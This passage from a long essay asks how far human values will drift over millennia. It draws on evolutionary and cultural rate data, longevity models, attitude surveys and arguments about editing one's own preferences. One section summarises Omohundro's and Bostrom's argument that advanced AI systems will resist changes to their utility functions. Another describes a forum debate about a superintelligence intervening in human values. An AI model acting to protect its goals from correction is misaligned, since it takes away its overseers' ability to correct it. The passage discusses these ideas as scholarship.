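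A short record would mislead forecasters if values changed in rare, large bursts. Suppose values normally stay within a couple of units of a centre, but a burst moves the centre by 20 units about once every million years. A 5,000-year record would have about one chance in 200 of containing a burst. Historians would probably see only small fluctuations and conclude that values were stable, even though a burst was more likely than not within the next million years.

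Biologists disagree about whether the bursts are real. Landis and Schraiber (2017), in *Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes*, also propose models with long calm periods and rapid bursts. But Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, find that biased random walks can account for large, abrupt shifts in mammals. A commenter under the blog post, writing as one of the paper's authors, says they warned against ruling out a plain random walk.

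The timing is also uncertain. When De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed the body-size data, they estimated that change starts to grow with time after about 72,000 years, much sooner than a million. They also tested a three-part scheme proposed by Thomas Hansen, one of Uyeda's co-authors, who argues in *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) that different processes dominate at different timescales. He notes that fossil series show changes about as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and that random-walk behaviour appears only over longer periods. De Lisle and Svensson found no strong support for the scheme, but Hansen's criticism of extrapolating from one timescale to another does not depend on it.

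### How far pots and bodies can stand in for values

Body size is convenient to study because it has natural units and can be estimated from fossils. It also has physical limits, since a mouse the size of an elephant could not stand up. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much people can care about honour. Why Evolution Is True says that researchers still need to test the pattern on traits other than body size. Human values differ from body size much more than teeth or wings do.

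Artefacts are closer to values in one respect, because people learn to make them from each other. But an artefact can stay the same while people's reasons for making it change. Perreault mentions the Japanese sword as an example of stability, because smiths have made it in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. In that time its owners could have come to see it as an heirloom or a work of art instead of a weapon, and measuring the blades would not reveal that change.

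Datasets like Perreault's also miss some of the largest changes. Measurements of arrowheads can show them getting longer or shorter, but the data end when people switch to guns. He notes that archaeologists often can't tell rapid cultural change from the arrival of a different people, so his sample may leave out the fastest changes. A study of values would have the same problem if it tracked how strictly people observed a religious fast, because the data would end when they left the religion.

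Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to social norms, institutions and political structures. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions*, did study social organisation. They estimated how quickly various features of it changed in sub-Saharan Africa, and in island southeast Asia and the Pacific. Features that changed relatively quickly in one region tended to do so in the other, which is evidence that cultural change follows some general rules. But relative rates do not show how far any feature will move, and how a family is organised is different from what its members value.

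Culture probably changes in bursts too. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a prehistoric record of brief "cultural explosions" separated by long periods of little change, which contain smaller shifts. Its examples of dramatic shifts include the Neolithic revolution, the change from foraging to farming. Morris counts two great transitions in the last twenty thousand years, so a million-year wait does not apply to human societies. If his theory is right, the present is also a bad time to measure an ordinary rate of change, because the switch to fossil fuels is so recent that values may still be adjusting to it.

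The arithmetic of change in pots and bodies also applies to values, so a rate that holds for a century need not hold for a millennium. But the specific numbers, including the slope of −0.6 and the million-year wait, can't be transferred to them without evidence that nobody has.

### A clock that runs on growth

Hanson projects past change in another way, by economic growth instead of years. In his Overcoming Bias post on fear of the future, he takes as premises that humans are culturally plastic, that cultural change has roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He thinks past trends and the best theories suggest this speedup.

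He concludes that people's descendants will probably soon have very different values, even without AI. He also considers a world in which a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that values keep pace with economic growth. Cultural plasticity only means that values *can* change a lot, and faster growth threatens present values only if the premise holds. Perreault's finding weakens the case for it, because part of the speed-up in the cultural record may come from shorter intervals of measurement. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson also says that the same rate of change was more socially disruptive a hundred years ago, when people were moving from the country to the cities, than it is now, when most changes happen out of sight. If so, a doubling of the economy does not always change people by the same amount,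 which counts against a tight link between growth and values.

Suppose every doubling of output brings the same typical shift in values. According to Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson estimates that output now doubles about every 15 years, while a few centuries ago it doubled every thousand years, and 20,000 years ago every quarter of a million years. At 15 years per doubling, output would double about 266 times in 4,000 years, growing by a factor of roughly 10^80.

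The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so an economy that large would need to get as much output from each atom as the whole world produces today. It couldn't reach most of those atoms, because nothing can travel more than 4,000 light years in 4,000 years. People might find ways to create value that use hardly any matter, but a gain of 10^80 times is very hard to believe. A clock that measures time by economic growth must therefore slow down soon by the standards of a million years. If growth sped up fiftyfold, as Hanson's third premise requires, the same 266 doublings would take only about 80 years.

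This limit still leaves room for enormous change. At one doubling per thousand years, ten thousand years of farming produced about ten doublings, and the industrial era has added perhaps another ten. That makes about twenty doublings since foraging, and 266 would be thirteen times as many. If values kept moving in one direction with each doubling, they could change thirteen times as much as they have since foraging. If they followed a random walk, they would typically change between three and four times as much, which still gives little reason to hope that present values will survive.

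After those 4,000 years, however, the same premise implies very little change over the remaining 996,000. Hanson's argument therefore supports a forecast of large, early change much better than one of endless change. He could reply that economies can collapse and grow again, allowing any number of doublings over a million years, or that values will keep drifting after growth stops, through fashion or because children copy their parents imperfectly. The second reply may well be true, but then growth would no longer determine the rate of change, and forecasters would again have to choose between a random walk and a pull-back using evidence that can't distinguish them.

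### The mammal with the lengthening tail

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses a thought experiment to criticize forecasts based on past trends. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that can read and do science. It finds that mammals' tails have kept getting longer since the dinosaurs died out (a trend Tomasik says he made up), so it predicts that they will continue to do so. A person today who forecasts a compassionate posthuman future from a few centuries of widening moral concern could be making the same mistake.

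The story is a convincing warning about trends. A few centuries is a very short record, and a random walk often moves in one direction for a while. A trend also needs something to keep it going. If moral concern has widened because people got richer, there is no reason to expect it to keep widening after growth stops.

Tomasik goes further. He thinks today's humans will plausibly differ from their descendants as much as they do from that mammal, in values as well as everything else, and that anyone who says "this time is different" bears the burden of proof. He would also find it very surprising if, out of all the life that has existed on Earth, the values of 21st-century humans happened to be the ones that lasted.

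Tomasik's story can't support a claim that strong by itself. His mammal lived 50 million years ago, but his future date is the year one million, so the comparison allows fifty times as long for the change. Tomasik could answer that culture and technology work much faster than natural selection, as Perreault's results suggest, but that is a separate argument with its own uncertainties. The present is also an unusual period in the history of life. If growth at today's rates can last only a few thousand years, this is true whether or not present values last. It doesn't show that people alive now will have lasting influence, since they may only be living when values change fastest. But it gives us less reason than usual to doubt claims that they are special.

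The mammal also has more in common with us than the story suggests. It presumably fed its young, feared predators and enjoyed food, and its human descendants still do all of these things. Whether its preferences survived depends, again, on how abstractly we describe them.

Tomasik accepts that human values have been fairly stable on some core principles, and suggests this is partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. If he is right, shared biology is what pulls values back toward a centre in the pull-back model, and the pull would be strongest for values that depend directly on how brains work, such as attachment to one's children. Natural selection could take a very long time to move that centre, but people who could redesign brains, or computer systems whose goals are easy to edit, might move it within a few years.

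## Would much longer lives slow the change?

Every known rate of change in human values comes from societies in which nearly everyone died before the age of 100. Some of that change happened through cohort replacement, in which younger people replace older ones who die, and the population's average views shift even if nobody changes their mind. If medicine let people live for a thousand years, replacement would be much slower. But each person's values would have far longer to change, so the overall effect depends on how much people's values change while they are alive.

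### Replacement when nobody changes their mind

Suppose first that people's values never change after they join the population. Let *m* be the population's average score on some value, *e* the average score of new entrants, and *L* the mean lifespan in years. If the population stays the same size, about 1/L of its members die each year and newcomers take their places, so each year the average moves by

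m′ = (e − m) / L

The equation assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die. That is wrong for people today, but it would be roughly right if people never aged and the only causes of death were accidents and infections.

Longer lives slow the change by an amount that depends on why newcomers differ from everyone else. They may differ because technology keeps altering the conditions in which children grow up, so that *e* moves at a fixed speed whatever older people think. With a lifespan of 80 years, the population moves at the same speed as its newcomers but stays 80 years' worth of movement behind them. If the lifespan then jumps to 1,000 years, the gap is the same at first, but newcomers replace only one person in 1,000 each year instead of one in 80. The population therefore slows at first to 80/1,000, or 8 per cent, of its old speed.

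The slowdown doesn't last, because the newcomers keep moving. As the gap widens, each replacement shifts the average further, and after *t* years the speed, as a share of the old one, is

1 − 0.92 × exp(−t/1,000)

Alternatively, newcomers may get their values from the people already alive and add a small departure *d* of their own. Then e = m + d, and the equation becomes m′ = d/L. The gap between e and m stays at d, so the speed of change falls by a factor of 12.5 and stays there.

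| Years after lifespans rise to 1,000 | Speed if newcomers move at a fixed pace | Speed if the living form the newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 500 | 44% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 8% |

In the first case, longer lives only delay the change, and the delay levels off at 920 years. Over a million years, that reduces the total change by less than 0.1 per cent. In the second case, a million years contains 1,000 lifespans instead of 12,500, so the total change shrinks in proportion, by a factor of 12.5. If each generation departs from its elders in a random direction, the typical total change shrinks by a factor of only about 3.5, the square root of 12.5.

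Real children learn from both their elders and their surroundings. Suppose they take 90 per cent of their values from the living and 10 per cent from conditions that keep changing. The population's values then take ten times as long to return to their old speed of change, reaching 95 per cent of it after about 30,000 years. So longer lives permanently slow the change that comes from replacement only if nothing outside the living population keeps changing newcomers' values. On Morris's theory, a society's source of energy changes their values, at least whenever the society adopts a new one. But new sources might come more slowly if the engineers and investors were also a thousand years old.

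Population growth would also weaken the slowing effect of longer lives. If births exceeded deaths by 1 per cent of the population each year, newcomers would make up about 1.1 per cent of the population annually even if people lived for 1,000 years, compared with 1.25 per cent in a stable population where people live for 80. But no population could grow at that rate for ten thousand years.

### Adding change within lives

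To allow for people who change their minds, add a term *w* for the average yearly change among those already alive:

m′ = (e − m) / L + w

If living people shape the preferences of newcomers, average preferences change at a rate of d/L + w, where *d* is how much newcomers differ from their elders, *L* is the average lifespan, and *w* is the rate at which the average person changes. People changing during their lives then contributes more than newcomers replacing the dead when w × L is greater than *d*, that is, when the average person changes more over a lifetime than newcomers differ from their elders.

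Suppose newcomers differ by one unit from the people they replace, and each person shifts by a tenth of a unit over 80 years. In a population with 80-year lifespans, replacement accounts for ten-elevenths of the change. The two effects are equal at a lifespan of 800 years, and change within lives is larger at 1,000 years. At that point the total speed of change has fallen by a factor of about six, rather than the 12.5 it would have fallen by if people never changed during their lives. Lengthening lives therefore slows a population's change by less and less, provided that people keep changing at the same rate.

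Individuals can change a lot without changing the average. If half the population became more religious over nine centuries and the other half became less religious by the same amount, *w* would be zero, even though nobody still had the values they started with. Someone who wants their own values to last has to worry about change in either direction.

### How much do adults change?

The General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, interviewed some of the same people three times over four years, in three overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 of its items to test whether changes in people's answers last. Someone with a settled view may occasionally give a different answer but will return to the usual one, so the first two answers should predict the third equally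 well. If people instead update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been noise or passing moods, about 129 of the 257 would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, or 0.8 per cent of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change. About 40 per cent of the items showed no sign of lasting change, and on most items less than 1 per cent of people seem to have made a lasting change in two years.

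*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a follow-up using a different statistical method, found that settled views explained the data better than updating in 71 per cent of 536 comparisons. Updating did better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The follow-up also helps with a weakness of the first study, whose method could not detect everyone shifting in the same direction, the kind of change that *w* stands for. A model with no updating and no shift in the average fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably.

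Four years is very short compared with a thousand, though, and a rate of change that matters little in an ordinary life could have a large effect over a much longer one. Suppose 0.8 per cent of people lastingly changed their answer to the abortion question every two years, and that everyone was equally likely to be among them each time. About 21 per cent would change at least once in sixty years of adulthood, and about 98 per cent in a thousand years. These figures probably overstate the effect, because answers to that question were more changeable than most and a few people may account for many of the changes.

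The rate of change is also uneven. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading American politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can still change if circumstances do. A person who lived for a thousand years would see many such shifts in opinion, and could end up with very different views even after resisting most of them.

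Other researchers find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses panel data to follow people through their lives and finds strong support for lasting change within individuals, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides disagree partly because they ask whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that individual change is common but generally small. That seems the safest summary for adults who live about 80 years.

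Whether the rate would hold for centuries depends on why people's views settle with age. In Kiley and Vaisey's study, updating differed with age on 22 items, and younger respondents updated more on most of these. Respondents over 30 showed no sign of updating their political views or their trust in other people. Few people's brains have declined much by that age, so jobs, marriages and accumulated experience seem more likely causes than brain ageing. A treatment for ageing might keep people open to change if brain ageing were the cause, but it would leave the other causes in place.

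Some change with age may also be predictable. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports new research that finds regular shifts in personal values as people get older. If every cohort went through the same shifts, they would not change the population's average values as long as the mix of ages stayed the same. Longer lives would change that mix, and no study can show how values shift after the first century of life.

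### Sixty-three years in Scotland

Psychologists have followed personality for longer than values, though the two are not the same. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on six characteristics such as perseverance, conscientiousness and originality. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced as many of the pupils as possible, and 174 took part again at about 77. They rated themselves on the same characteristics, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

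The simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics over the 63 years. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between the raters, stability of moods showed significant continuity, and conscientiousness came close to significance. The study doesn't establish that a person becomes somebody else within one lifetime, because a teacher comparing a boy with his classmates and an old man comparing himself with his friends may apply different standards. The sample was also small, and it was unrepresentative because those who took part again had scored higher on intelligence tests as children and their teachers had rated them as more dependable.

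The starting age also matters. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study that found far more stability in middle-aged men, whose scores on 13 personality scales correlated between 0.28 and 0.74 over thirty years. Much of the change since age 14 may therefore have happened in early adulthood, which lives of any length include. All these correlations measure whether people keep their rank relative to others, so they can be low even if the population's average doesn't change.

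People tend to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach and colleagues asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed over the past decade or how much they expected to change over the next. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. This held for values as well as personality and tastes. If people misjudge ten years, we should put little weight on their confidence that they would still care about the same things after 900.

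The comparison is imperfect, however, because one group of people remembered a decade and a different group predicted it, and memory can exaggerate change. People may also predict little change without underestimating it. A woman who expects her values to change but doesn't know in which direction may sensibly give her present values as her best guess, so her forecast would show no change even though she expects a lot.

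### What happens when eminent people die

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared about 3,000 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

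After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The additional papers came mostly from people outside the subfield, drew on newer ideas and were especially likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used money or editorial power to exclude outsiders. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge them.

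If values work the same way, replacement has a larger effect than the equation implies, because one influential person's death can free many living people to say and do something new. Longer lives would then reduce *w* as well as slow replacement.

But the evidence supports only part of Planck's claim. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. The effect was also small and imprecise for the oldest stars, so it may depend on losing someone at the height of their influence. The newcomers didn't produce more in total, since they wrote fewer papers elsewhere, and Azoulay and colleagues call the implications for social welfare "ambiguous". In science, experiments can also eventually show that an idea is wrong, however many of its supporters are alive, but there may be no equivalent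 test for a bad value.

### Would ending ageing entrench bad values?

Critics of efforts to end ageing worry that people with bad values would never leave the population. Kiley and Vaisey report that in 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. If people had lived for 1,000 years, newcomers would have made up only 3 per cent of the population by then. Even if none of them had supported such a law, replacement alone would have cut support from 40 per cent to just under 39.

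That calculation leaves out everyone who changed their mind. With ordinary lifespans, about half of all adults are replaced over thirty years, and this turnover alone would roughly halve support unless it was concentrated among the old. Support fell much further, so many living people probably changed their minds, and long-lived people could have done the same. They might have done it more slowly, since a view is easier to give up once its defenders are dying out.

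In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) makes a milder case for replacement. He compares a world in which everyone lives 80 healthy years with an equally populous one in which everyone lives 100. Over five centuries, a quarter more people would live in the 80-year world, and he thinks their "new blood" would do a society more good than the experience of additional old people. He argues similarly for a mandatory retirement age in universities. In the replacement model, raising lifespans from 80 years to 100 would at first slow change by only a fifth, so a critic of 1,000-year lives could accept much of what MacLean says and want to go further.

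Death removes good values as readily as bad ones, so relying on it to improve a society's values is risky. People who have lived under a dictatorship may be the most determined to prevent another, and in a long-lived society they would still be voting centuries later. If a society were returning to slavery, the deaths of people who remembered abolition would speed its return. Relying on generational replacement means assuming that newcomers' values are reliably better than their elders', and newcomers' approval of their own values is weak evidence of that.

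Term limits and retirement ages can also bring new people into positions of influence, and they do far less harm than death. MacLean's comparison with universities arguably supports the other side, because a professor who retires makes room for a younger one without dying. Such rules would matter more if people lived for centuries. They might fail against a ruler who refused to leave, but the problem then would be the ruler's power more than the length of the ruler's life.

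Longer lives would also affect how much of the change people endorse. When a view disappears because its holders have died, nobody knows whether they would have accepted the view that replaced it. If people rarely died, most change would require those who held the old view to change their minds. Some would do so only to fit in, but they could still remember what they used to think and object.

### Can one character last a thousand years?

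The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would be intolerable. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) sets out his argument and replies to it. Williams's example is a 342-year-old woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has lost interest in everything. Williams thinks she has run out of categorical desires, which are desires that give a person a reason to go on living. The desire to have a tooth treated is not categorical, because people want treatment only on the assumption that they will be alive anyway.

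Williams holds that a person's character disposes her to seek some experiences and not others, and that the range she seeks is finite. If her character stays the same for long enough, she will exhaust that range and become bored. She could escape by becoming someone with different interests, but Williams also requires that her future connect with the aims that now make her want to survive. In both cases her values change, because she either loses her strongest desires or acquires others that her present self may not care about.

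If Williams is right about boredom, that is a reason to expect more change within one life than the surveys show. But he may not be right, and nobody has lived long enough to settle the matter. Greene points out that some people happily repeat the same walk, the same gardening and the same dinner every day. MacLean sees no reason why somebody should tire of *Pride and Prejudice* if enough time passes between readings. Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, could not imagine ever being bored with life and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored.

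Greene's main reply is that repetition bores people only if they remember it. If people remember the recent past fairly accurately and slowly forget what came before, they could enjoy the same experience every few hundred years as though it were new. Their characters could stay constant because they would never notice that they had exhausted anything.

Fading memory would preserve only a person's more general values, though. In Greene's own example of a very long life, the person knows that one day she will be unable to remember the details of how she lives now or the people she cares about. She may still be affectionate in a thousand years, but she won't love the same people. Her promises and loyalties would also fade once she had forgotten the reasons for them.

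Very long lives could themselves change what people value, even if nobody died. MacLean thinks projects matter to people partly because choosing one means never having time for many others. He adds that people build cathedrals and protect forests partly as a legacy for those who come after them, and that this motive would disappear if everyone now alive lived for ever and nobody new arrived.

Greene also replies to Williams that doctors could treat boredom as they now treat depression, by acting on the brain. Patients don't usually think an antidepressant has turned them into someone else, so a person might keep her identity while a drug restored her interest in life. Her desires would then last as long as she chose to keep restoring them.

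## What happens once people can edit their own preferences?

Self-modification is the deliberate change of one's own mind by drugs, genes, implants or software. A drug that restored someone's interest in life would be a mild form of it. Many people already modify themselves in a small way by taking Ozempic, which reduces hunger, because they would rather want less food. Stronger tools might let people add or remove any desire they liked. If people used those tools to keep their values as they are, values would change less than ever before. But the tools could also remove the limits biology has set so far, and values might then change much faster.

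### Why an agent would refuse the pill

The prediction of stability comes from work on AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, or rankings of outcomes, from modification. In one example, which Tomasik quotes, an arsonist changes a book-loving agent's utility function so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would then stop collecting books and start destroying them. This outcome is terrible by the agent's current ranking, so if it can foresee the outcome, it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, calls the utility function the most precious part of a system.

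*Preference stability* gives a human version of the argument, in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he does not want anyone to commit murder and expects that he would if he took it. It makes no difference that he would be content with his new desires afterwards.

In symbols, the agent accepts an edit to its values only if

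Σ P(o | edit) × U(o) > Σ P(o | no edit) × U(o)

The edit would replace U with another ranking. The new ranking changes P on the left-hand side, since an agent with different values acts differently and brings about different outcomes. But the agent scores the outcomes on both sides with U, because U is the only ranking it has when it chooses.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, since any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. He also lists cases in which an agent would change even its final goals. It might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others could trust it in a deal, or change its goals because others care what they are. It might already want to become an agent that acts from compassion. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store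 and will almost never affect a decision. In all these cases the agent still decides by its present goals, so the argument rules out only edits that look bad by those goals.

### Would people fix their values in place?

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expects the argument to apply to humans once they can fine-tune their own values. At present, learning and ageing change what people want, and he would worry about an old person who still had the values of a five-year-old. But AI systems may become very good at manipulating people, perhaps on behalf of other people, which would give anyone who could lock in their values a reason to do so in self-defence. Longer lives would strengthen that reason, because values would have more time to change.

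If people could edit their own preferences, many children would choose to keep the values they had before adolescence, so some people might end up with an adult's intelligence and a ten-year-old's values. Parents could give their children values that never changed, including cruel ones, and humanity might split into factions with incompatible values. Armstrong thinks these factions might get along better than people do now, because nobody would waste effort trying to convert anyone and they would still have practical reasons to compromise.

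A weakness of the argument from self-defence is that a technology for locking in one's own values could also lock in someone else's. A government or a parent might use it on people before they could use it themselves. It would also preserve whatever values people held when they used it, and the example of the children suggests that there is no obvious age at which to stop changing. If Armstrong himself had full control over his values, he would leave them some room for moral progress but keep them from moving too far from where they began.

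### Taking off the limits

Grace is less confident that control would bring stability. If parents could choose their children's traits, children might resemble their parents more than they ever have. But even if all parents chose children with exactly their own values, some would have more children than others. Suppose one couple in a hundred belongs to a group that averages 2.2 surviving children, and everyone else averages 2. If everyone kept their parents' values, the first group would become the majority after about 49 generations, or roughly 1,500 years.

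Parents may not want copies of themselves either. In Grace's example, parents who like fudge decide that their children would be better off without that taste and with a stronger work ethic. If many parents made choices like that, values could change very fast, and genes chosen for other reasons might also alter values as a side effect. Grace says people have had a safety net until now because each generation is genetically much the same as the last, but genetic engineering could remove it.

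Adults could also change themselves gradually. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, describes how someone might come to accept permanent artificial bliss, which few people find appealing now. On a bad day, they adjust their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so they make another adjustment, which they can do at any time.

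Sotala compares humanity's situation to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer had to produce protein coats, so the strands that copied themselves fastest outcompeted the others. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala thinks similar constraints have preserved human nature, and that once technology removes enough of them, minds without our fundamental values will outcompete minds that have them.

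RNA has no preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what people would choose. The two parts of Sotala's case also imply different futures. Someone who did nothing but feel content would soon be outcompeted for resources by someone who worked without pause. Competition between minds might therefore prevent universal bliss, but perhaps only by forcing everyone into drudgery, and neither outcome would preserve much of what people value now.

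### An AI that wants whatever people want

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong thinks editing could change human values radically even if superintelligent AI systems served people faithfully. People might ask such a system to help remove their tendency to dehumanise enemies. The system would then serve their changed values, they would decide on another change, and the process would repeat. He compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weather vane on its front points. Even if most people supported every change on reflection, the values that emerged after a thousand changes might have nothing in common with present ones. He puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50 per cent.

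His main reason is that human values are complex. He guesses that they could vary along about a billion dimensions, and expects them to take a random walk. The number of dimensions matters because a random walk along a single line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, while one in a very large number of dimensions almost certainly never will. But he bases the guess on how much information genes and books contain, which is a poor guide to how many ways values can vary.

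One critic replies with essentially Omohundro's argument. Learning new facts should change people's instrumental values, but a change in terminal values is almost always bad by the standards of those who hold them. The critic argues that a superintelligence would notice that people's values were heading for a random walk and intervene. Even a crude solution would be better than the random walk, such as curing many diseases, preventing anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switching itself off. Another commenter adds that a system that really served people would not simply do whatever they said they wanted at each moment.

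Both objections assume that the system serves people's lasting interests. The forecaster worries that designers will make it serve the wishes of whoever is alive at the time, because giving priority to an earlier generation looks like value lock-in. He accepts that the problem can probably be solved if people think about it before they build the system. The two sides therefore disagree more about what designers will build than about what editing does to values.

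A third commenter asks what would keep people's values changing. If people edited their values only to remove inconsistencies or to cope with new conditions, they would eventually run out of reasons to edit them, and their values would stop changing. The forecaster replies that many changes in values are no better thought out than fashions. At present, biology pulls people back from such fashions. But if a society that could edit preferences developed a craze for blue cheese, parents could give their children genes for loving it, and the love would outlast the craze.

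Editing preferences could make it easier to return to earlier values. Tomasik suggests that societies' goals have drifted partly because humans cannot make exact copies of themselves or return to earlier brain states. People who kept a record of their old values could restore them if they still wanted to.

### How humans differ from the book-loving agent

The forecaster also treats Ozempic as proof that people will pay to change their goals, while his first critic says that these people are only pursuing other goals, such as health. The critic seems right about this case, because someone who takes the drug to live longer is judging hunger by values she already has. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* gives a similar example. People with untreated pollen allergies have to care about pollen, and nobody thinks they lose anything important when a drug lets them stop.

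The essay asks whether people's willingness to edit away a concern shows that it has no moral significance. It may show only that they don't think it has any. For example, a prison guard who finds his pity for the prisoners a nuisance might be glad to delete it.

The guard's case also shows what is wrong with treating a person as one utility function. He feels pity but wants to be rid of it, and there may be no fact about which of these reflects his real preferences. Tomasik describes brains as collections of competing impulses whose relative strengths rise and fall. Without editing, an impulse that is weaker today may prevail tomorrow, but a person who can edit their preferences could make whichever impulse is strongest at the time permanently dominant. The guard's values might then be very stable, but they would depend on his mood when he first used the technology.

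According to Bostrom, humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. That uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about making them permanent, since any mistakes in a person's best guess would become permanent too.

Many people also want to be different. A selfish man may wish he cared more about others, and a believer may wish she were more devout. These changes are consistent with Omohundro's argument, since they serve a desire the person already has, but we can't tell from it where they will end. Once the man cares more about others, he may want to care even more.

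Even people who want to keep their values may not know how. *Preference stability* notes that a less capable agent might not understand which modifications lead to which outcomes, so it could want to improve itself without changing its preferences but not know how. The first people with editing tools would probably be in that position, because they would only partly understand the brains they were changing.

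### A hundred small steps

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) changes the story about Gandhi so that the pill reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent, and he gets $1 million for taking it. He would still be very peaceful, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. Suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi would like to stop after five pills. However, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five, and he sees nothing wrong with going down to 90 per cent of his original reluctance. Later versions reason the same way, and eventually he goes on a killing spree in Delhi.

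The original Gandhi could have avoided this by predicting that he would go on to take the later pills. He would then have counted the murders against the first pill and refused it. The story is therefore consistent with Omohundro's argument, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on foresight, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can approve every change and end up with values it would originally have fought to avoid.

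To see how quickly small changes add up, suppose that each self accepts a successor that shares 99 per cent of its values, and that each step replaces a random 1 per cent whatever the earlier steps replaced. After *n* steps, the expected share of the original values that remains is

0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 37 per cent after 100 steps and 0.7 per cent after 500. If people edited themselves once a year, they would lose nearly all their original values within five centuries. Even one edit every 2,000 years would add up to 500 in a million years. People who edited annually could keep half of their original values for a million years only if each edit replaced no more than about one value in 1.4 million.

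The result assumes that the losses are independent. If each step replaced a different 1 per cent of the original values, none would be left after 100 steps. But people might only ever edit a fifth of their values, such as their tastes and moods. If each step replaced 1 per cent of the total, picked at random from that fifth, the loss would level off at a fifth.

| Steps | Each step replaces only original values | Each step is independent | Only a fifth of values are open to change |
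|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 82% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 80% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 80% |

So over long periods, the belief that people would never edit their deepest values matters more than how cautious they are at each step. All three columns also give every value equal weight. If Yudkowsky is right that losing boredom alone could ruin the future, a person could keep 99 per cent of her values and still lose most of what made the rest worth keeping.

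Accidents accumulate in the same way. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky says that an AI system is guaranteed to go wrong over a billion self-modifications if it cannot prove each one correct, because each has its own chance of failure. If that chance is one in a billion, "guaranteed" is an exaggeration, because the system would again have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. If it is one in a hundred million, the system's chance falls to about one in 22,000.

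A long chain of changes to a person's values can be value drift even if each self endorsed the next, because the original person might reject the result after informed reflection. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes such a chain, which starts with Armstrong wanting to be more altruistic. Successive versions of him extend their concern to all sentient creatures and then to all living things. The seventh version also values objects and dislikes their destruction.

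The original Armstrong would presumably reject that ending, but people can be wrong to reject a chain because of where it leads. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* describes an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for Black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He correctly sees where the reasoning leads, but he mistakenly counts that against it.

### When fences hold

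Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a line that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. He would then collect $5 million and stay at 95 per cent. The fence holds every later self to the original Gandhi's decision, however many more offers he receives. Marriage vows, which Tomasik gives as an example of goal preservation, work in a similar way.

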